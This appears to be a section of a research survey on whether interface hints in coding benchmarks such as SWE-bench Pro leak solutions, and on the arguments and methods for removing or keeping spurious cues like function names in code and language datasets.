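The study's "Declaration" format gives each name, what kind of thing it refers to, the file it belongs in and, for a function, its signature. A signature lists the function's inputs. One Pro task asks the agent to add a way of detecting language settings to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The hint for its new function contains this information:

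```text
Name:      get_best_parsable_locale
Kind:      function
File:      lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py (new)
Signature: get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)
```

An agent can now put the function in the location the tests use and make it accept their inputs. It still has to work out how to find the available settings and choose between them.

The full hint for this task is thirteen times as long. It includes the command to run (`locale -a`), the settings to prefer (`C.utf8` and `en_US.utf8`) and the error to raise. The command reveals part of the method. The preferred settings and the error are harder to classify, because the agent would need to know them if the tests check for those exact results.

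Even the short hint reveals something about the solution, because the function's name and optional `preferences` input suggest that the function should choose the best available setting from several candidates. A placeholder name would give the agent less help, but the tests already use the original name, so changing it would require changing the tests too.

### How the hints affected scores

The researchers tested different hints on 68 Pro tasks for which DefUse found at least one name. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

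| Hint | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Names only | 22.1% | 10.3% | 54.4% |
| Declarations | 29.4% | 14.7% | 73.5% |
| Declarations and behaviour, one layout | 72.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Declarations and behaviour, another layout | 27.9% | 23.5% | 57.4% |

Declarations helped all three models more than names alone did, probably because a function with the right name in the wrong file still causes an import error. GPT solved 38 tasks without hints, 37 with names alone, and 50 with declarations.

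Adding descriptions of behaviour raised DeepSeek's score from 29.4% to 72.1%, or 49 of the 68 tasks. With a hint that had similar contents in a different layout, it scored only 27.9%, so the higher score doesn't establish that the descriptions gave away the solutions. The researchers warn against comparing 72.1% and 27.9% directly. The 30-task gap between such similar hints also makes it hard to know how much of the original increase came from the extra information. GPT did worse with the longer hint than with declarations alone.

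Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions after seeing the original solution. They weren't taken from SWE-bench Pro, so the results don't directly measure how much the benchmark's human-written requirements reveal.

Each model attempted each task only once with each type of hint, and one task is worth about 1.5 points. DeepSeek solved 15 tasks with names and 20 with declarations, a gain of 7.4 points. If that gain came from ten new successes and five new failures, its standard error would be about 5.6 points. GPT's gain of 12 tasks, or 17.6 points, from declarations over no hint is more convincing. With 16 new successes and 4 new failures, its standard error would be 6.2 points. But on the 44 tasks from FEA-Bench, declarations added at most two successes for any model, so the benefit may not extend far beyond Pro.

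### Why a higher score can't settle the question

Suppose an agent solves 35 of 100 tasks. It also writes working solutions to another 25, but they fail because they use the wrong names. Disclosing those names would raise its score to 60, which is a better measure of its ability to program.

If the agent instead had no idea how to solve those 25 tasks until a hint told it which commands to run, its score would also rise from 35 to 60, but the hint would have done part of the work that the benchmark was meant to test. Because the scores are the same in both cases, a reader can't tell from them whether the hint repaired the tasks or leaked their solutions.

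Renaming could help identify solutions that failed only because of missing interface details. Researchers could take the failed solutions that an agent wrote without hints, change the names to those used in the tests, move the functions to the right files and rerun the tests to see which solutions pass. The hint study did not include this check, though Aggarwal and Hu used the same principle when they loosened the tests and reran existing solutions.

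### Scoring necessity against disclosure

The hint study instead asked GPT 5.6 Luna to judge each piece of information in the hints on three scales from 0 to 3:

- Necessity (*N*) is 0 if the description already states the information, 1 if an engineer could find it in the existing code, 2 if the project's conventions strongly suggest it and 3 if the original author chose it freely.
- Disclosure (*D*) is 0 for a name, location or way of calling something, 1 for what the code does, 2 for how it does it and 3 for text that almost reproduces the solution.
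- Guidance (*G*) runs from 0 for a plain fact to 3 for an instruction the agent can follow directly.

The overall score is

margin = *N* − max(*D*, *G*).

A freely chosen name that reveals nothing else would score 3 − 0 = 3. A description with a necessity of 2 and a disclosure of 2, because it also explains the method, would score at most 0. The table shows the average scores.

| Information | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance | Margin |
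|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| Kind | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 |
| File path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Short description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Detailed description | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 | −0.13 |

Detailed descriptions were about as necessary as names, but they revealed much more of the solution. This supports the study's preference for declarations, although part of the result comes from how the scale is defined. It counts names, locations and signatures as zero disclosure even when they hint at what the code should do, as `get_best_parsable_locale` does.

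The margin is also an unreliable guide to what an agent needs. File paths have a margin close to zero, partly because they reveal where to work, but a test that imports a function from a particular file will fail without the right path. The kind of thing a name refers to has a much higher margin, yet DeepSeek solved 14 tasks when given it along with the names and 15 when given the names alone. Names average less than 2 for necessity, so the judge must have considered some of them recoverable from the description or the existing code. DefUse therefore seems to disclose more names than necessary.

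The judge rated each signature and description three times, and all three ratings agreed for 94% of signatures but only 41% to 42% of descriptions. The researchers also tested whether it could identify which of 31 names already existed in the project. It was right about all 31 when given code search results, but only 18 without them. The evidence that descriptions leak solutions depends on the disclosure and guidance scales, which the researchers did not validate in this way and on which the judge was least consistent.

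## How much of a name's information should be removed?

A benchmark developer who discloses the name `get_annotation` accepts that it hints at the solution, because the tests can't run without it. The researchers who cleaned the Juliet suite instead gave its functions random names. Both decisions suit their tasks, but researchers disagree about the general rule. Some treat any word that predicts the answer as a flaw in the dataset, while others think removing such words takes away information people normally use.

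### The case against every cue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that when a task tests understanding of language, no single feature should reveal anything about the answer. They call a task with this property a competency problem. If it has two labels, then for any feature *x*,

p(label | *x*) = 0.5.

This rules out even words that seem to be fair evidence. "Amazing" appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a reviewer can use it sarcastically or put "not" in front of it, so a competent reader looks at the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. They object when a model can use it to raise its score on a test of language understanding. By the same argument, a model that classifies a function from one word in its name may often be right, but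 its score is poor evidence that it can read code.

They also provide a statistical test for finding such words:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information.

Suppose half the functions in a dataset are flawed, and the word "parse" appears in the names of 400 functions, of which 230 (57.5%) are flawed. Then *z* = 0.075/0.025 = 3.0. Only about one word in 740 would score this high by chance, but a researcher who checks thousands of words will find several that do. Gardner and colleagues checked 28,000 words in SNLI and limited the chance of even one false alarm to 1%, which requires a *z* of about 5. By that standard, "parse" is not a proven cue. It would be one in a dataset four times the size with the same 57.5%,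 where *z* would be 6.0.

Collecting more data in the same way therefore doesn't remove a cue. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who discards an example with probability *r* whenever the word appears with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples containing the word, the share with the other label is then 1/(2 − *r*), however many examples the writer produces. Discarding about a quarter of the "wrong"-label examples produces the 57.5% in this example.

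In SNLI, the test flagged many common words that earlier counts had missed, such as "for" and "to". Models had learned these weaker cues too. When the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, the 50 words with the highest *z* for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 lowest did. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

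### The case for keeping names

Programmers choose names to tell other people what their code is for. *On the Naturalness of Software* describes programming as a way to communicate with people as well as to instruct a computer, and tests whether code is as repetitive as ordinary language. The researchers trained simple models to predict each token from the few before it and measured the models' uncertainty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely choices.

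English measured just under 8 bits per token, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 256 equally likely options. Some Java projects measured under 2 bits, or fewer than four options. Much of this gap comes from brackets, semicolons and other fixed syntax, and without them code is only slightly more predictable than English. But a model trained on part of a Java project predicted the rest of it better than it predicted other projects, even though they all used the same syntax. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits. The study measured all tokens together, so it doesn't show how much of this regularity comes from names.

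If readers rely on names, a test without them measures an unusual skill. That skill matters for analysing scrambled malware, but most programmers rarely see code full of `var1` and `var2`. Removing names can also make a model perform worse. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) had a model suggest a function's name from its code. Replacing the identifiers with placeholders lowered the model's F1 score by 13% for Java and 30% for Python.

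A cue can be reliable even if it has no direct effect on the answer. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and brightness at night. Changing the tide would not change the light, but both follow the phases of the moon, so one can help predict the other. Similarly, the ending of a drug's name doesn't affect how the drug works, but an international standard keeps the link between them stable.

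### What would be left without any cues?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that Gardner and colleagues' standard is both too weak and, if extended, too strong. Balancing a dataset means adding or deleting examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. Their toy dataset has four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
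| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs. It would then classify all four phrases correctly but misclassify "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well can leave nothing to learn from the data. For example, if each phrase is added again with the opposite label, "very good" is positive once and negative once. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the general point that if the longest text in a dataset has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words leaves nothing to learn. They don't know whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the cues and keep enough information.

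Their second objection is that people need default assumptions. When asked who the president of the United States is, people assume the question is about the present. A dataset balanced so that the usual answer was no more common than the others would stop a model from learning that default. Defaults can also mislead, as when people assume that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the largest city. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather teach models to recognise when the context overrides a default, and to ask or decline to answer when the context is missing. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to stop a model from learning at all.

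The argument about combinations shows a limit of complete balancing, which is much more drastic than renaming functions. Models trained on Juliet with random names could still learn from the code. The argument about defaults applies more directly to names. A function called `parse_date` probably parses a date, but a model can't learn this from data in which names never mean anything.

### How removing a cue can lower accuracy

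Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a cue can make a model perform worse even when the rest of the input contains the same information.

In a version of their example, the correct answer depends on two real features, *a* and *b*, and the cue *s* is a mixture of the same two:

*y* = 2*a* + 2*b* and *s* = *a* + *kb*.

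The only training example has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Training gives the model the set with the smallest sum of squares, as it tends to do for models of this kind.

- Without the cue, it gives *a* a weight of 2 and *b* a weight of 0. The sum of squares is 4.
- With the cue, it gives *a* and *s* a weight of 1 each and *b* a weight of 0. The sum of squares is 2.

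Now test both models on *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, where the correct answer is 4:

| Value of *k* | Cue | Prediction without the cue | Prediction with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The training example contained no information about *b*, so the model without the cue ignores it. The other model takes *b* into account through the cue. This helps when the cue and the correct answer depend on *b* in a similar way (here, when *k* is between 0 and 4) and hurts otherwise. A function's name could have the same effect. A programmer who writes `copy_unchecked` has summarised a property of the code, and a small training set may not contain enough examples for a model to learn that property.

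Khani and Liang also tested this on real data, including online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. They replaced 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", with a single special token. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. But when they swapped in the least favourable of these words for each comment, the original model's accuracy dropped to 74.9%, while the masked model's stayed at 89.0% because its input was unchanged. Masking therefore lowered accuracy by about 1 point on ordinary comments and raised it by 14 in the worst case. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, since some remarks are toxic about one group and not about another.

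Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. In a second linear example with two cues, each had a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raised the other's weight to 1. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) acknowledges this risk in its own method of reducing shortcuts and concludes that developers need reliable ways to find every shortcut. This is a reason to clean comments, file names and printed messages in a bug dataset along with function names.

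These losses are largest when training data is scarce. Khani and Liang used only 500 labeled comments, and in an experiment with images of digits, the loss in accuracy shrank as they added examples. They also used the model that could see the cue to label extra data, then trained a model without the cue on those labels. This raised accuracy on the comments from 89.0% to 89.6%, recovering about half of what was lost.

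### Predicting the answer and changing it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that are often confused in this debate. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would not change the correct label.

Suppose reviewers usually like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" is then informative about the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive, so the label is invariant to the word. If "not" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, it is uninformative on its own, but adding it to a sentence can reverse the meaning.

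Applied to names in a bug-finding dataset, the distinction gives four cases:

| Name | Predicts the label? | Could changing it change the correct label? |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" in the name of a flawed function | Yes | No |
| `process_data`, equally common in flawed and sound code | No | No |
| A call to `memcpy`, more common in flawed code | Yes | Yes |
| A call to `memcpy`, equally common in both | No | Yes |

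Gardner and colleagues' test would flag "bad" and, in the third row, `memcpy`. But `memcpy` determines which library function runs, and calling a different one could add or remove a flaw. It therefore has to stay in both the third row and the fourth, where the test would flag nothing.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the label even though changing them should not affect it. In this table, only "bad" is such a feature. Identifying these features requires knowledge of the task, because counts of words and labels can't show whether changing a feature should change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that features like `memcpy`, which affect the answer but don't determine it, are more common in language tasks. A model should use these features together with their context, so deleting them or training the model to ignore them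 is not a good solution.

### Subtracting the misleading part

Gao and colleagues tried to keep the useful information in names while reducing the harm. In their opening example, a model correctly names a sorting function `sort`. When they rename the function's variable `arr` to `f`, the model suggests `open`, probably because `f` often stands for a file in functions that open one.

Their method, CREAM, runs the same model on three versions of each function: the code without its identifiers, the identifiers alone, and the two together. During training, the model learns to give the right answer from each version. When it is in use, the method adds up the three sets of scores but reduces the weight of the one based on names alone:

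final score = code only + both together + (1 − *α*) × names only.

The setting *α* runs from 0, which leaves the names-only score intact, to 1, which removes it. With some invented scores and *α* = 0.6, the method corrects the mistake:

| Suggested name | Code only | Both together | Names only | Plain sum | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.24 |
| `open` | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

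Names still influence the result through the combined score for names and code. The method assumes that names help when the model reads them with the code and mislead when it guesses from them alone. This is only roughly true, since a guess from a good name is often correct.

For the main test, Gao and colleagues replaced each identifier with another one from the same dataset. The table shows the results for CodeBERT.

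| Task | Original names, standard | Original names, CREAM | Swapped names, standard | Swapped names, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming functions (F1) | 40.8 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Finding flaws (accuracy) | 63.5 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| Classifying programs (accuracy) | 98.0 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 97.6 |

CREAM recovered about a third of the performance CodeBERT lost on function naming and most of what it lost on finding flaws. CREAM barely reduced performance when the names were accurate. These results are the best of three runs, so typical results may be a little lower.

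Almost two-thirds of the improvement came from the three-part training, and the rest came from the subtraction. On PHP functions with swapped names, CodeBERT scored 23.4 with standard training, 31.3 with the three-part training alone and 35.8 with the subtraction as well. The best *α* depends on the names in the code the model is used on. Scores peaked at around 0.6 with the original names but kept rising up to 1 with swapped names, so a developer can't know the best setting without knowing how reliable the names will be.

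### Dropping a few training examples

Another approach leaves every name in place and removes the examples that teach the model to depend on the cue. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that these examples may be very few. They drew a line through 100 pictures of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a network to classify small pictures. Then they drew the same line through test pictures of another class.

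When the 100 training pictures were the easiest to recognise, the network learned to ignore the line, but when they were the hardest, it misclassified nearly all the test pictures with a line. The network could identify an easy picture from its real content, but for a hard one the line was the simplest way to reduce the loss.

The researchers then trained a network to tell men from women in photographs where only men wore glasses. Removing the hardest photos of men with glasses, about 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing as many as 97% of the easiest ones made no difference.

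They also tested the method on MultiNLI, a text inference dataset in which words like "not" often accompany contradictions. Pruning raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples from 65.9% to 75.9% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.1%. In their table, an older method that gives more weight to the worst-performing groups scored higher on both measures, at 77.7% and 81.4%, although they describe their results on such benchmarks as state of the art.

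Pruning is harder when a cue is strong, because the cue makes examples easy for the model. In the dataset of 1,000 functions, the 25 flawed functions with ordinary names would probably be hardest for a model that had learned to search for "bad". Deleting the hardest examples would remove the only evidence against the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports this concern with a mathematical analysis in which a cue shifts an example's loss regardless of how clear its real content is. For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use labels that show which examples contain the cue, and prune only among those.

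Even pruning would not work in Juliet, because every flawed function has the cue, and the cue would still predict the label perfectly however many examples were removed. Renaming is simpler and keeps all the examples.

The pruning also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attempt to remove a cue from trained networks by training them further without the examples that contained it. After 70 more passes through the data, as many as in the original training, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

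### When suppressing a cue also suppresses the skill

The same trade-off appears in recent work on changing the model instead of the data. One common technique, regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that it can weaken useful features along with the shortcut.

Penalising squared or absolute weights doesn't favour a useful feature over a cue that always agrees with it in the training data. Suppose a total weight of 1 across the two gives the right answer. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when the weight is split equally, so the useful feature gets 0.5 instead of 1. A penalty on the weights' absolute size is the same for every split, so the model may put all the weight on the cue.

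*SteerRM* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models, which score other models' answers and can favour elaborate formatting. The researchers measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between formatted and plain answers. Subtracting this difference reduced the bias but also suppressed signals the model needed to judge content. They largely avoided this damage by splitting the activity into many narrower features and suppressing only those linked to formatting.

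If a model learns only the shortcut from its training, removing the shortcut leaves nothing useful from that training. The method in *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) removes part of the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. On four datasets with natural shortcuts, it reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut before accuracy suffered much. On a fifth, a set of film reviews with an artificial marker, the marker was the only thing the model could learn from the training, so removing the shortcut meant undoing the fine-tuning altogether. A model trained on Juliet with its original names could end up in a similar position if it learned only to look for "bad".

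*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes several copies of an input, each with a different version of the cue, and averages the model's predictions. It changes neither the training data nor the model. If a model gives a function a 90% chance of being flawed under the name `bad_copy` and 30% under `good_copy`, a simple average is 60%, whichever name the function had originally.

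Matton and colleagues prove that the best predictor that ignores the cue is a weighted average of this kind. But the right weights depend on the training data, and in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabeled examples. Their method for choosing among averages performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data.

### A criterion for removing a name

Eisenstein's distinction suggests removing a name when changing it should not change the right answer. This leaves some shortcuts in place. In a question about Jean Marais's native language, replacing his name with another actor's can change the correct answer, so the name has to stay even though it helps a model guess.

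A variable name is easier to assess. The function below is the averaging example from the renaming tests:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return total / len(prices)
```

In output prediction, the correct output for the list [2, 4, 6] is 4.0 whether the variable is called `prices`, `temperatures` or `var1`. The criterion therefore supports removing the name, as long as the replacement is easy to read.

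Even here, renaming a variable can sometimes change the program's output. If the function contained `print(f"{prices=}")`, Python would print the variable's name along with its value. A developer can catch such cases by comparing the program's output before and after renaming.

Giving the same answer after renaming also does not prove that a model understands the function, since a model that always answered 4.0 would do the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which make a change that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the answer. A sensitivity test for this function could replace division with multiplication, which changes the correct output from 4.0 to 36.

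In code summarisation, the same variable name can be part of the evidence. A good summary of the original function is "calculates the average price". If every mention of prices were changed to temperatures, the program would do the same arithmetic, but the summary should refer to the average temperature. The criterion therefore supports keeping the name.

This affects how to interpret the lower summary scores that Le and colleagues found after renaming. When all the names are placeholders, the best possible summary of this function is "calculates the average of a list of numbers". Lowering the score because the summary doesn't mention prices would penalise the model for omitting information that wasn't in its input.

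If the summary only had to describe the calculation, the developer could remove `prices` here too, because "Calculates the average of a list of numbers" would be correct under any name. The instructions and the marking scheme therefore need to specify whether a summary should explain what the code is for or only what it does.
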